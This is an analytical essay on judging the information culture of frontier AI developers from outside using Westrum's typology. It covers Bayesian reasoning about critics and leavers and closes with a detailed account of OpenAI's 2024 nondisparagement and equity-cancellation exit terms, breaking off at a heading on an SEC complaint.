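# Judging the information culture of frontier AI developers from public evidence, using Westrum's typology

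## Westrum's three types of organisation and what they say about messengers and failure

An organisation's information culture is how it habitually passes on, uses or blocks information, especially bad news. The American sociologist Ron Westrum, who spent decades studying aviation, hospitals and a naval weapons laboratory, distinguished three types of organisation. Information serves the powerful in a pathological organisation, the department and its rules in a bureaucratic one, and the mission in a generative one. People who run airlines, hospital wards and software teams use the typology to examine their own organisations, where they can ask the staff. An outsider judging how an AI company treats bad news has only public evidence: statements, contracts, letters, press reports, court records, policies and incident reports.

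When a safety researcher leaves such a company and criticises it in public, the departure shows that at least one informed person disagreed strongly enough to go, but much less about how the company handles bad news. Managers may have punished the researcher for raising a problem, or nobody may have answered, or managers may have looked into the problem and explained at length a decision the researcher still could not accept. The resignation letters might look much alike in all three cases, even though Westrum would classify each company differently.

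Frontier AI developers, or labs, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015, makes ChatGPT. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2021. Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging two research groups, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has an AI division. Elon Musk founded xAI, the maker of Grok, in 2023. Other labs include DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France.

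### Culture as a pattern of response

Westrum devised the typology in 1988, but the usual reference is a later paper for a medical journal. Westrum's *A typology of organisational cultures* (2004) defines culture as an organisation's pattern of response to the problems and opportunities it meets, and compares it to a person's personality. As an illustration, it cites the political scientist Robert Putnam, who found that the Italian regional governments that adopted their budgets on time were mostly the ones that answered their mail promptly. Any attempt to judge a lab from outside assumes that habits cluster in this way, so that seeing a few of them gives some basis for guessing the rest.

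Leaders set the pattern, because staff watch what they reward, punish and fund, and adjust. Where leaders care most about their own power and glory, people treat information as a weapon or a possession. Where leaders care about rules, positions and turf, people send information through the standard channel, whether or not it arrives in time. Where leaders care about the mission, people get information to whoever needs it, when they need it.

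*Getting information flow* (Westrum, 2016), a talk to a Canadian transport safety summit, defines information flow as getting information from the people who have it to the people who need it. Westrum chose to judge organisations by it for two reasons. He thinks it helps cause good or bad performance, since failures of flow turn up in many major accidents. He also thinks it is a sign of the rest of the culture, because the conditions that let information move tend to favour cooperation and problem-solving too.

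One of his cases in that talk is Jimmy Savile, the British television celebrity who abused hundreds of women and children. Inquiries after Savile's death found that lower-level hospital staff often knew of the crimes, as did people in the BBC's studios, while top management in both places went on believing otherwise. Westrum's explanation is that nobody at the top wanted to hear it. A chief executive can therefore say honestly that no one ever brought a problem to the top, even in an organisation with a very bad information culture.

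### The six features

Westrum spelled out the three types in a table of six features:

| Feature | Pathological (power) | Bureaucratic (rules) | Generative (mission) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Low | Modest | High |
| Messengers | Shot | Neglected | Trained |
| Responsibility | Shirked | Narrow | Shared, along with the risks |
| Bridging between groups | Discouraged | Tolerated | Encouraged |
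| Failure leads to | Scapegoating | Justice | Inquiry |
| Novelty | Crushed | Leads to problems | Implemented |

A messenger here is anyone who reports a problem to people who can act on it. DORA, a Google research programme on software teams, reprints Westrum's table with "punished" instead of "shot", which is gentler but probably clearer.

Westrum illustrates the pathological treatment of messengers with a case from Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. In 2003 its chief actuary produced budget estimates that the administration disliked, and his superior threatened to fire him if he did not keep quiet. For the generative type, Westrum's 2021 talk *Information Flow Cultures* describes a prototype Redstone rocket that went off course and crashed. Repeated analyses found no cause, and the team was about to redesign the missile when an engineer admitted to having touched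 a circuit with a screwdriver and drawn a spark. That turned out to be the cause, and Wernher von Braun, who led the programme, sent the engineer a bottle of champagne.

Neglect is harder to picture because nothing dramatic happens. Jones and Kelly (2014), two health researchers at Cardiff University, point to several public inquiries into failing British health organisations where employees had tried to raise concerns, often over a long period, and had been ignored. They object that the literature mostly asks why staff keep silent, when in these cases staff had spoken up. So if a lab says "our people are free to raise concerns", we still need to know what managers did about the concerns people raised.

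Bridging, meaning contact across the boundaries between groups, can be hard to interpret. *Generative Organization* (Westrum, 2022) describes how the engineer John Houbolt pressed for the method that NASA eventually used to land on the Moon. Few valued the idea at first, and von Braun favoured a giant rocket instead. Houbolt went round the hierarchy and wrote directly to one of NASA's most senior managers. Westrum takes this as a mark of generative organisations, which often have some messenger able to bypass the formal channels. It could equally be a sign that those channels did not work, but NASA's adoption of the plan settles the matter in favour of Westrum's reading.

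Westrum uses "justice" in the failure row to mean that a bureaucracy responds to failure by establishing who broke which rule and what should follow. A generative organisation looks instead for what was wrong with the system. This sense of justice is different from the "just culture" that safety specialists speak of, which Westrum recommends.

The British psychologist James Reason uses the term "just culture" in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), a chapter on how to get people to report mistakes and near-misses. In a just culture, people know that they can report safely and where the line runs between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Reason rejects a blanket amnesty because a few acts, such as sabotage or reckless rule-breaking, deserve punishment, and staff would not believe in a system that excused them. So dismissing someone who once raised a concern does not by itself show that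 a lab is pathological. That depends on the grounds for the dismissal, which outsiders seldom know in full.

Reason also gives the "trained messengers" entry some practical content. From two successful aviation schemes he draws five conditions for good reporting:

- protection from discipline as far as practicable
- confidentiality
- a separation between those who collect reports and those who can punish
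- quick and useful feedback
- ease of reporting

NASA's scheme grew from about 400 reports a month to more than 2,000. At British Airways, the filing rate more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while the number of reports in the severe and high-risk categories fell by two-thirds in the later part of that period. But the two specialists on whom Reason relies, Sheryl Chappell of NASA and Mike O'Leary of British Airways, warn that disciplining even one person for a report could undermine trust and stop others from reporting. If they are right, one well-documented case of retaliation at a lab deserves more weight than a simple count would give it, because it can also discourage the messenger's colleagues from speaking up.

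### Six responses to a sign of trouble

The table describes standing habits. Westrum also identified six ways an organisation responds when someone notices a problem. An invented case shows how they differ. An engineer at a lab reports that the team released a model without running a safety test that the lab's own rules require.

- **Suppression** stops the message by silencing or punishing the messenger. The engineer's manager orders the report deleted and takes the engineer off the project.
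- **Encapsulation** isolates the messenger so that the message travels no further. The manager thanks the engineer, keeps the report inside the team, and quietly drops the engineer from the meetings where people discuss releases.
- **Public relations** leaves the problem alone and works on how it looks. The lab explains that the test was one of many, that the model did well on the others, and that safety remains its priority.
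- **A local fix** repairs the case at hand. The team runs the missing test on this model, and nobody asks whether other teams skipped it too.
- **A global fix** repairs the fault wherever it exists. The lab goes through all its released models, finds two more without the test, and runs it on them.
- **Inquiry** goes after the causes. The lab asks how a model could get out without the test, learns that managers had set the release date before anyone had scheduled the testing, changes the way it sets dates, and tells its staff what it found.

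Westrum treats suppression as the marker of pathological organisations. He links encapsulation, public relations and local fixes to bureaucratic organisations, and global fixes and inquiry to generative ones, though he puts this tentatively ("if these associations are correct"). *Pathological Organisations Do Not Learn*, a blog post on aviation safety, instead assigns encapsulation and public relations to pathological organisations, along with suppression. A lab that sidelines a critic and issues a soothing statement would therefore be pathological according to the post but bureaucratic according to Westrum.

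Bureaucratic organisations, the middle type, can still do serious harm. Westrum's main example of the three bureaucratic responses is how Canadian blood authorities handled suspicions in the early 1980s that HIV and hepatitis had contaminated the national blood supply. Officials played down doubts, silenced critics, moved slowly and misled the public. They kept distributing suspect supplies after safer, heat-treated ones became available. Westrum attributes more than 1,000 transfusion deaths to this.

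Westrum contrasts this with a case he calls unusual. In 1999, a urologist at Sturdy Memorial, a hospital in Massachusetts, noticed that biopsies had missed two cancers. An internal audit of 279 prostate biopsies found 20 wrong diagnoses. The hospital then announced that outside consultants would check about 6,000 more, told the state authorities, and wrote 88,000 letters to patients. The hospital said that neither its workload nor its finances suffered measurably.

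Real organisations also mix their responses. A lab could issue a reassuring statement and then start a thorough inquiry, and newspapers would report only the statement. A local fix may come from conscientious people in a poor system. Westrum cites work by Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams learn, on hospitals where staff worked around problems and the wider organisation never took note, because the channels for reporting them were absent, invisible or too slow.

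### How firm is the link to safety?

Westrum, more cautious than many who cite him, wrote that there were plenty of case studies supporting the typology but few systematic tests, and that the link between culture and safety needed more work before it could be called definitive. Many of the case studies also rely on hindsight, because the writer already knew the outcome when describing the culture that led to it.

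The best test Westrum had was another study by Edmondson, of nursing supervision in eight hospital departments. Staff reported far more errors where supervisors acted as coaches and encouraged openness than where they insisted on hierarchy, with a tenfold gap between the extremes. Edmondson had not set out to test Westrum's types, which makes the fit more impressive. But the study measured reported errors, and Westrum doubted that some departments really caught ten times as many as others. He thought staff in the closed departments probably fixed many errors without reporting them. Ranking the departments by fewest reported errors would therefore have put the most open ones last. Counting AI labs' published incidents runs into the same selection effect, because reporting habits determine which errors become visible.

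The evidence on outcomes was mixed. A 1986 study suggested that cooperation in intensive care units lowered patient deaths, but a follow-up did not support it. Edmondson and colleagues found that surgical teams with open communication were better at adopting a new technique for heart operations, a result about learning rather than safety. In software, DORA reports that a generative culture predicts software delivery and organisational performance, neither of which is a direct measure of accident prevention.

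According to Westrum, good information flow helps an organisation reach its goals, whatever they are, and safety may not be the main one. A lab whose staff all believed that their mission was to release the strongest model first could be thoroughly generative in pursuing it. News of a failed training run or a competitor's launch would reach the right person within the hour, but worries about misuse might still be ignored. Westrum expects generative organisations to be safer on the whole, but he calls the relation statistical, so a lab's place in the typology is only evidence about its safety.

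### A team, a company, a moment in time

Westrum applied his types to parts of organisations as well as to whole ones. The 2004 paper is mostly about medical units, and the departments Edmondson studied differed sharply from one another. Westrum uses the term "Cinderella" for a generative unit inside a larger organisation of another type. His example is China Lake, the Navy laboratory in the Mojave Desert that developed the Sidewinder missile although its orders allowed it only to test guided missiles. The Sidewinder was cheaper and better than its rivals. According to Westrum, the rest of the system hated the laboratory for succeeding at things it was not supposed to do.

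A safety team at a lab could be in that position. Its members might share bad news freely among themselves but meet resistance when they report it to management. A researcher who left such a team would be a good source on the team and its dealings with management, but a weak source on the habits of, say, the engineers who run the data centres. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division also belong to very large corporations with their own rules and leaders, so Google's culture may be of a different type from Google DeepMind's.

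Cultures also change, sometimes fast. Westrum credits a new captain with turning round the USS Benfold, an American destroyer, within months. Boeing, he says, declined from a generative culture after it merged with McDonnell Douglas. By his account, a new chief executive wanted the company to focus on making money, and a bureaucratic culture took over. He traces the fatal flaws of the 737 Max airliner to that change. Growth alone may also make a culture more bureaucratic. According to Shane Hastie's podcast interview with Adrian Peryer, start-ups are naturally generative, but specialisation later creates silos that slow the flow of information. Several labs have grown from small start-ups into major companies within a few years, so an account by someone who left early in that growth may not describe the lab's current culture.

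### Applying the typology to AI labs

No published work appears to place any AI lab systematically in Westrum's typology. One obstacle is that the standard instrument is a staff survey, which an outsider cannot give to a lab's employees. DORA holds that culture is a matter of perception and is best measured by survey. It asks staff to rate six statements from 1 to 7, including that people actively seek information and that messengers are not punished for bad news, and averages the ratings to score the team. Westrum was less committed to questionnaires. He wanted dimensions clear enough for people to locate their own organisations on them, and he classified navies, airlines and blood services by what they had visibly done.

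People judge labs on the same features under other names. Former employees who object to a contract that forbids them to criticise their old company are arguing about what happens to messengers. Journalists who ask whether a lab explained a failure or blamed someone for it are asking about the fifth row of the table. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies, covers their whistleblowing policies, the written rules for raising concerns and protecting those who do.

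## How outside evidence can and cannot separate the three types

Public evidence favours one of Westrum's types only if it is more likely in an organisation of that type than in the others, which is a stricter test than whether it fits the type. For example, an angry resignation letter fits a pathological lab, but angry people leave generative labs too, so the letter is evidence of a pathological culture only to the extent that such letters are more common at pathological labs.

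The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if another is true. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence cannot separate the two hypotheses, however dramatic it is. To use the ratio, multiply it by the odds you gave beforehand:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Two readers can agree on how strongly a letter favors one type over another and still disagree about the lab, because they started with different odds. Suppose a pathological lab is three times as likely as a generative one to produce the letter. A reader who started at even odds now thinks the lab is three times as likely to be pathological as generative. A reader who started at odds of 1 to 9 for pathological over generative moves to 3 to 9, and still thinks the lab is probably generative.

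### One critic among 200 leavers

The numbers in this example and the next are invented. Suppose 200 people leave a lab over a few years, and each decides independently whether to publish a criticism of it. Each has a 2% chance of doing so if the lab is generative and a 5% chance if it is pathological. The chance that at least one of the 200 does so is then 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, for the generative lab and 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or over 99.9%, for the pathological lab. The likelihood ratio is about 1.02, so an outsider who hears that a former employee has criticized the lab learns almost nothing about which of the two types it is.

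The number of critics is more useful. On average, the generative lab produces four critics and the pathological lab produces ten. With these numbers, exactly ten critics would favour "pathological" by about 26 to 1, and exactly four would favour "generative" by about 11 to 1. Six or fewer would favour "generative", and seven or more would favour "pathological".

But this only works if you know how many people left. If 500 people had left instead of 200, the generative lab would also produce ten critics on average. Outsiders can usually count the critics, but they often have to guess how many people left, and a lab that has grown fast may have many more leavers than it had two years earlier.

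By the same arithmetic, silence from all 200 would favour "generative" by about 500 to 1. That conclusion would not be justified for a real lab, because it depends entirely on the assumption that leavers are free to speak.

### When a contract changes what a statement means

A single leaver who had a serious safety concern is much more likely to speak out than the average leaver. Suppose this person speaks out with probability 0.6 if the lab is pathological, 0.4 if it is bureaucratic and 0.2 if it is generative. If the three types were equally likely beforehand, the probability of each type after a statement is its figure divided by the sum of all three, which is 1.2. The probability that the lab is pathological therefore rises from 33% to 50%.

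Then add a nondisparagement agreement, a contract that forbids a person to criticise the company, even with true statements. Say the pathological lab goes after anyone who breaks it, so the chance of a statement there falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The bureaucratic lab has the clause in its standard paperwork but seldom acts on it, and the chance falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The generative lab has no such clause and stays at 0.2. The sum is now 0.6, and the same statement has the opposite effect:

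| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a statement, no gag clause | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Probability of the type after a statement | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Probability of the type after silence | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| Chance of a statement, with gag clause | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability of the type after a statement | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| Probability of the type after silence | 38% | 29% | 33% |

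With the clause in place, a public statement lowers the probability of "pathological" from 33% to 17%, because a pathological lab would probably have prevented it. Silence now raises that probability slightly, whereas without the clause it would lower it. A reader who does not know about the clause will therefore update in the wrong direction in both cases. This matters in practice because OpenAI's exit agreements contained such a clause until 2024.

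For a reader who thinks the clause is as likely to exist as not, the two sets of chances average to 0.35 for "pathological", 0.35 for "bureaucratic" and 0.2 for "generative". After a statement, the probabilities of the three types are 39%, 39% and 22%. The statement still counts somewhat against "generative", but it no longer separates the other two types.

The reversal depends on these numbers. If the gag clause had cut the chance that a former employee of a pathological lab speaks out only from 0.6 to 0.45, a statement would still have favoured "pathological". The clause reverses the evidence only when it makes former employees of pathological labs less likely to speak out than those of other labs. The use of such a clause is also separate evidence about a lab, possibly stronger than any statement by a former employee.

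### Ten statements from one team

In the version without a gag clause, a former employee's public statement is three times as probable at a pathological lab as at a generative one. If ten former employees speak out, and each decides independently, the ratios multiply to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the evidence that the lab is pathological looks conclusive.

Suppose instead that the ten worked on one team, left after the same quarrel, and would all have published once the first did, whatever type of lab it was. Then the ten statements together have a ratio of 3, the same as a single statement. Real groups of critics fall between these extremes. They are closer to the ratio of 3 if they had the same manager, drew on the same documents or wrote their statements together. Five newspaper articles that rely on one anonymous source have the same weakness. Critics from different teams and years who describe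 the same treatment without having compared notes are much closer to independent.

Members of one team are also poor witnesses to the rest of the company, and independence would not fix this. Amy Edmondson, whose hospital research Westrum used, told Harvard Magazine (*Secret Errors Kill*, 2001) that willingness to challenge a mistake is a property of small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and depends on particular doctors and nurse managers.

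### Losing an argument and being blocked

The content of a statement matters as much as the number of people making it. Suppose two researchers leave a lab. One writes that the company is building dangerous systems too fast and should slow down. The other writes that a model failed a safety test, and that a manager ordered the result kept out of the release review and took the researcher off the project a week later.

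A researcher who wants the company to slow down disagrees with its strategy. Leaders at any type of lab might hear that view in full, answer it and carry on, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the criticism is weak evidence of how information flows there. The criticism may still be correct, and it may matter a great deal for the lab's safety. A researcher who reports that a test result was hidden is describing suppression, in Westrum's sense, which should be rare in a generative lab.

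Many statements, such as "leadership wouldn't listen", are too vague to assign to one of the three types. An account is easier to classify if it says what the person reported, to whom, how the recipient responded, and what happened to the person afterwards. Colleagues or documents can then confirm or contradict it. But missing details are only weak evidence against a critic, who may have left them out because of a contract or to protect former colleagues.

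Even a detailed account of retaliation has a limited likelihood ratio, because people sometimes mistake a routine reassignment for punishment, and generative labs reassign people too. If, to use invented numbers again, the chance of such an account were 20% at a pathological lab and 2% at a generative one, the ratio would be 10. That is strong evidence, but a reader with good reasons to think well of the lab could reasonably wait for more.

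### When more bad news is a good sign

There appear to be no published figures on how often people speak out at each type of lab. Researchers in other fields have compared visible signs with what goes on inside organisations, and have sometimes found the opposite of the relation one would expect.

Edmondson's 1996 paper on hospital units, which Westrum drew on, is the best-known case. She had expected better-led units to have fewer drug errors. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of the paper for practitioners, trained investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. They checked charts every day, visited the units and collected confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, counting those that harmed a patient and those that could have. In addition, 159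 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their units. Units that rated their nurse manager's coaching higher tended to have more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Staff volunteered some errors that would not otherwise have come to light, and investigators found others in the patients' charts. Edmondson could therefore partly check whether the open units were simply more willing to report errors. The volunteered errors correlated with coaching at 0.79. The correlation for errors found in the charts was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Another researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, spent time in the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit that was clearly out of place.

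With only eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be chance. Edmondson accepted that her data could not separate the errors people made from those that were detected, so the study does not establish that the open units were safer.

The contrast between volunteered errors and those in the charts suggests treating incidents that an AI lab discloses differently from those that outsiders discover on their own, such as when users post a chatbot's harmful answers. A disclosed incident reaches the public only if staff report it and managers agree to publish it, so a generative lab might well disclose more incidents than a pathological lab with worse products. Incidents that outsiders find are more like the errors in the charts and allow a fairer comparison, although a product with more users also has more people looking for its faults.

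Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found something similar in business. They had data on the internal whistleblowing systems of more than 900 public companies, which took reports on issues such as accounting, harassment, workplace safety and theft. Their summary, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), compares how much each company used its system, measured partly by the number of reports, with its later legal troubles. An increase in use of one standard deviation, a common measure of a sizeable difference between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over the following three years. In the first year alone, the figures were 3.9% and 8.9%. Heavier use was not associated with more complaints to regulators.

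A natural explanation for these results, and the one Stubben and Welch favour, is that internal reports let managers deal with problems before they end up in court. They point out that if more reports simply meant more wrongdoing, lawsuits should have risen with them. But good management could produce both the reports and the scarcity of lawsuits. The companies that used their systems most were also older and more profitable, and among the larger companies for which data existed, the heavy users had stronger corporate governance. For someone judging a lab from outside, the link between more reports and fewer lawsuits matters more than its cause. On this evidence, a headline that made a lab with 300 internal reports in a year look worse than a lab with three would probably be misleading.

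Selection effects, the distortions that arise when some people or events are more likely to become visible than others, also shape news coverage. Before a problem at a lab reaches a newspaper, someone has to notice it, be willing to talk, be able to bear the consequences, and find a reporter who thinks readers will care. Labs differ at each of these steps. A company that many journalists follow will seem to have more dissent than an obscure one with the same habits. If little dissent is visible at a lab, its staff may be content or frightened, or outsiders may not be watching.

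### What leavers hold back

Much of the public evidence about labs comes from people who have left. Research on ordinary departures suggests that the recorded reasons for leaving depend heavily on who asks and who records the answers.

Campion (1991), in *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover*, compared three accounts of the same departures from a university. One was the official form, which the leaver's supervisor filled in. The others came from surveys that Campion sent to the supervisors and the leavers themselves, three to 15 months after the departure. For 278 departures he had all three, and some reasons were much more common in one account than in another (each figure is a share of all the reasons given):

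| Reason for leaving | Official form | Supervisor's survey | Leaver's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with supervision | 0.4% | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| Dissatisfied with working conditions | 0.4% | 4.1% | 7.6% |
| Lack of promotion | 1.1% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Personal factors | 11.3% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Higher wages or career opportunity | 30.7% | 28.3% | 24.1% |

Dissatisfaction with supervision appeared on one official form, while about 44 leavers mentioned it. Part of the gap comes from the form, which allowed only one reason and required an explanation for awkward ones. But supervisors hardly ever named themselves as the cause even in their own survey, which had neither restriction. The leavers' accounts are also imperfect, because people may judge a former boss more harshly as time passes, and Campion left some sensitive cases, including some firings, out of the survey of leavers. Campion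 concluded that any single source was badly incomplete.

Leavers also hold things back when the employer asks them directly. The psychologist J. R. Hinrichs compared the reasons people gave managers in exit interviews with those they gave later in a mailed questionnaire, and the two sets did not correlate significantly, according to *Discussion Willingness in the Exit Interview* (Giacalone, 1988). Giacalone asked 99 workers to imagine that they had resigned and to say how freely they would talk. Those who imagined liking and trusting the personnel manager were significantly more willing to talk on eight of 12 topics, including their supervisor and top management. Feelings about the company made a significant difference on only one. Because the resignations were imagined, the result is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that someone might say little to the personnel department and a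 lot to a journalist they trust.

For *The Effectiveness of Exit Interviews in Reducing Employee Turnover*, Johns interviewed ten people who were leaving a publishing company in Sydney. All ten were careful not to damage their relationships with the company. One was counting on his manager for a reference, another thought she might want to come back, and all of them worried about the effect on colleagues who stayed. The company put the main reasons for each departure into a monthly report to its parent company and filed the rest. The criticism that leavers did offer led to almost no changes.

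So an outsider's view should hardly change when a lab announces that a researcher has left for personal reasons, or when the researcher posts a warm farewell, because both are nearly as likely after a bitter departure as after a happy one. Public criticism is better evidence of what the person really thinks, because the critic accepts the risks that the leavers in Sydney avoided. But the people who can accept those risks are unusual. They may have savings, a secure new job or no wish to work in the industry again.

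Accounts from leavers alone also cannot show whether the people who stayed have the same complaints. *Evaluating Reasons for Nursing Turnover* contrasted exit interviews, which lacked this comparison, with a study that followed hospital nurses for a year and compared those who resigned with those who stayed. In a hypothetical lab where 40% of leavers complain about management but only 5% of the remaining staff would, something may have happened to the leavers in particular. If 40% of the remaining staff would also complain, the complaint does not explain why the others left, though it may be a worse sign for the lab as a whole.

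### What can be read from an official reply

When a lab answers its critics, outsiders can at least see how it responds to bad news, without relying on anyone's recollection. Gillespie and Reader (2025), in *The complaint handler's bind*, argue for studying organisations this way. Few people admit in a survey to being defensive, so their written replies to complaints are better evidence.

The two researchers used Care Opinion, a British website where patients describe their treatment and hospital staff reply in public. They took 2,352 pairs of stories and replies, 991 of which began with a story containing some criticism, and coded the replies for six defensive tactics:

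- redirecting the person to another office
- evading the specific issue
- treating a reported fact as a feeling ("we are sorry you felt let down")
- dismissing the complaint as too vague, without asking for more detail
- closing the matter, with no follow-up
- fixing the problem for that one patient only

One hospital replied "Thank you for your feedback" to a patient who had written 767 words about surgery that damaged an organ and staff who dismissed the symptoms.

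In 6% of the replies, staff reported that the organisation had learned something. Gillespie and Reader found 16 cases (0.7%) of a specific change that clearly came from the patient's story, such as a new sign or a different menu. Yet 12% of replies contained phrases about being a "learning organisation" or striving to improve. If labs are like hospitals in this respect, a lab's statement that it takes concerns seriously and is always learning has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A named change that outsiders can check is much stronger evidence.

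Staff reported less learning where replies to criticism redirected the person, evaded the issue, called the complaint too vague or fixed only the individual case. Apologising for how the patient "felt", which irritates many readers, had no such link, and neither did closing the matter. Readers were more likely to mark a reply as helpful if it offered a fix for one patient, which is Westrum's local fix and does nothing for the next patient. Public approval of a lab's response may therefore be a poor guide to its quality. Flat denials and insults were almost absent, probably because readers would have objected, so their absence from a lab's public replies is only weak evidence of a good culture.

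Gillespie and Reader could not see what happened inside the hospitals, so they could not tell whether a bland reply followed a thorough investigation or whether a thoughtful one led to any change. They also doubt that defensive staff are the root cause of the problem. Most of the people who replied, where their role was known, were not clinicians. They had to answer complaints about matters they had no power to change, and apparently could not admit this in public, so an evasive answer was often the best they could give. A spokesperson at an AI lab may be in the same position. If so, the spokesperson's reply is better evidence of what the lab lets its spokespeople say than of what its engineers do when a model fails a test.

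## Exit contracts: OpenAI's nondisparagement agreements of 2024

On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI had been making departing staff promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused stood to lose pay they had already earned. Piper had seen the contract, and her news site, Vox, published a set of the documents five days later. The documents are better evidence than a resignation letter in one respect, because they record a standing practice in the company's own words and don't depend on anyone's memory or temper.

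### What leavers had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units of a holding company, which gave them a share in OpenAI's future profits. Under the standard schedule, a quarter of a grant vested after one year and the rest vested monthly over the next three. Tech workers regard vested equity as theirs, like salary already paid. With OpenAI valued at about $80 billion, one person's vested equity could be worth millions.

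The published papers include an exit letter and a "General Release" that OpenAI (2024) used that year. The letter told leavers to sign a release of claims within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units. By signing the release, they accepted that:

- they would make no disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI, its officers, staff or investors to any third party, with no end date
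- they would keep the terms secret "now and forever", except from their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family
- OpenAI could take back the equity, and recover its legal costs, if it established a breach
- they gave up their legal claims against the company, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing

In return they kept the equity they already had, and the release offered them nothing else.

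The agreement's wording is slightly narrower than Piper's summary. The ban covers statements "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and the secrecy clause mentions the agreement's terms, whereas Piper wrote that even acknowledging its existence was a violation. The release also left people free to give information to government agencies. But few departing employees would have wanted to test these limits with millions of dollars at stake.

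Departing employees also had little time to ask a lawyer, and most gave in and signed. The release expired after seven days, although the letter said 60. Piper's second Vox report described one employee who asked for another week and was reminded of the deadline. Another asked for two more weeks, and an OpenAI representative replied that not signing could affect their equity, adding "we're just doing things by the book".

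After one man refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and said instead that he would be unable to sell them. Because OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, staff can usually sell only in a tender offer, a sale to investors that the company arranges. Newsio (2024), reposting a CNBC report, counted three such rounds up to March 2024. Someone excluded from all future rounds might never be able to turn their units into cash, however much they were worth on paper.

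Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the nondisparagement agreement. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is generally smarter than people. He believed that refusing meant giving up about 85% of his family's net worth. Because he had not signed, he could talk about the choice, which people who had signed could not safely do.

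### What the executives knew

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said the company had never used it, and apologised. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago". He took the blame for the delay.

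Neither account fits the documents well. Kwon, then general counsel, had signed the exit letter that made keeping the units conditional on the release. OpenAI was still using such language on 29 April 2024, apparently after his team had caught the problem.

Altman's signature appears three times on the company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), part of the holding structure for staff equity. The agreement, dated 10 April 2023, opens with a notice that the duty to develop safe AI for all of humanity takes precedence over profit. Further in, it gave the company several kinds of power over people who had left:

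- Their units fell to zero unless they signed a general release of claims within 60 days.
- The company could also cancel the units of some members it had removed, for instance because it judged in good faith that keeping them would seriously harm its interests.
- It could buy out a former member at any time, at what the agreement called fair market value.
- The manager, an OpenAI entity for which Altman signed, decided who could sell in a tender offer.

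The signatures do not prove that Altman had read the 60-day clause, which is on page 51 of a dense legal text. The published extract also does not mention nondisparagement. Employers ordinarily want a general release of claims, and Altman could have known about the release without knowing that the form also contained a nondisparagement clause. But his statement was about cancelling equity, which the 60-day clause allows. When Vox asked how the provisions had got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologized for the distress and did not answer directly.

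Whether or not Altman's statement was true, the episode counts against a generative culture at OpenAI, at least in the part of the company from the personnel department to the top. If he knew about the threat to departing employees, he misled his own staff about how the company treated them. If he did not, the news never reached the chief executive, even though departing employees had faced the threat for about five years and some had objected in writing. Westrum made a similar point about the BBC and the hospitals in the Savile case, where top management's ignorance was part of the problem.

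### Release from the clause and the power to block sales

On 22 and 23 May OpenAI said it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, and wrote to former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described this as a release of most past employees. The exception was for people whose agreements were mutual, meaning OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. These reportedly include Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder and chief scientist who had resigned that month, and probably some of the people who left to found Anthropic. The exception covers few people, but they may include several of the best-informed.

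OpenAI took longer to address its power to exclude people from tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked. In June, according to TechBullion, the company added that this was true regardless of "what they signed at departure". Both statements concerned price, but another CNBC report, which Newsio (2024) also reposted, found that former staff typically sold months after current staff, and that in at least two rounds they could sell no more than $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current employees.

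That month OpenAI told staff that current and former employees would take part equally, and it withdrew a provision that had raised fears of forced buybacks. By December, Fortune (2024) was reporting looser rules for a new sale, after criticism that earlier rules had penalised former staff who joined competitors. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported talks about a much larger sale, with former employees again among the sellers.

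So OpenAI changed how it used the power and may have given it up, but when asked, it avoided saying whether it had. In a letter in the summer of 2024, Brian Schatz and four other U.S. senators asked Altman to remove any provision that could penalise public critics, for example by excluding them from tender offers. In reply, Kwon promised that OpenAI would not enforce nondisparagement agreements except in specific cases, NDTV reported. On tender offers, he repeated that the company had never cancelled vested equity, which did not address the senators' request.

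### The complaint to the SEC

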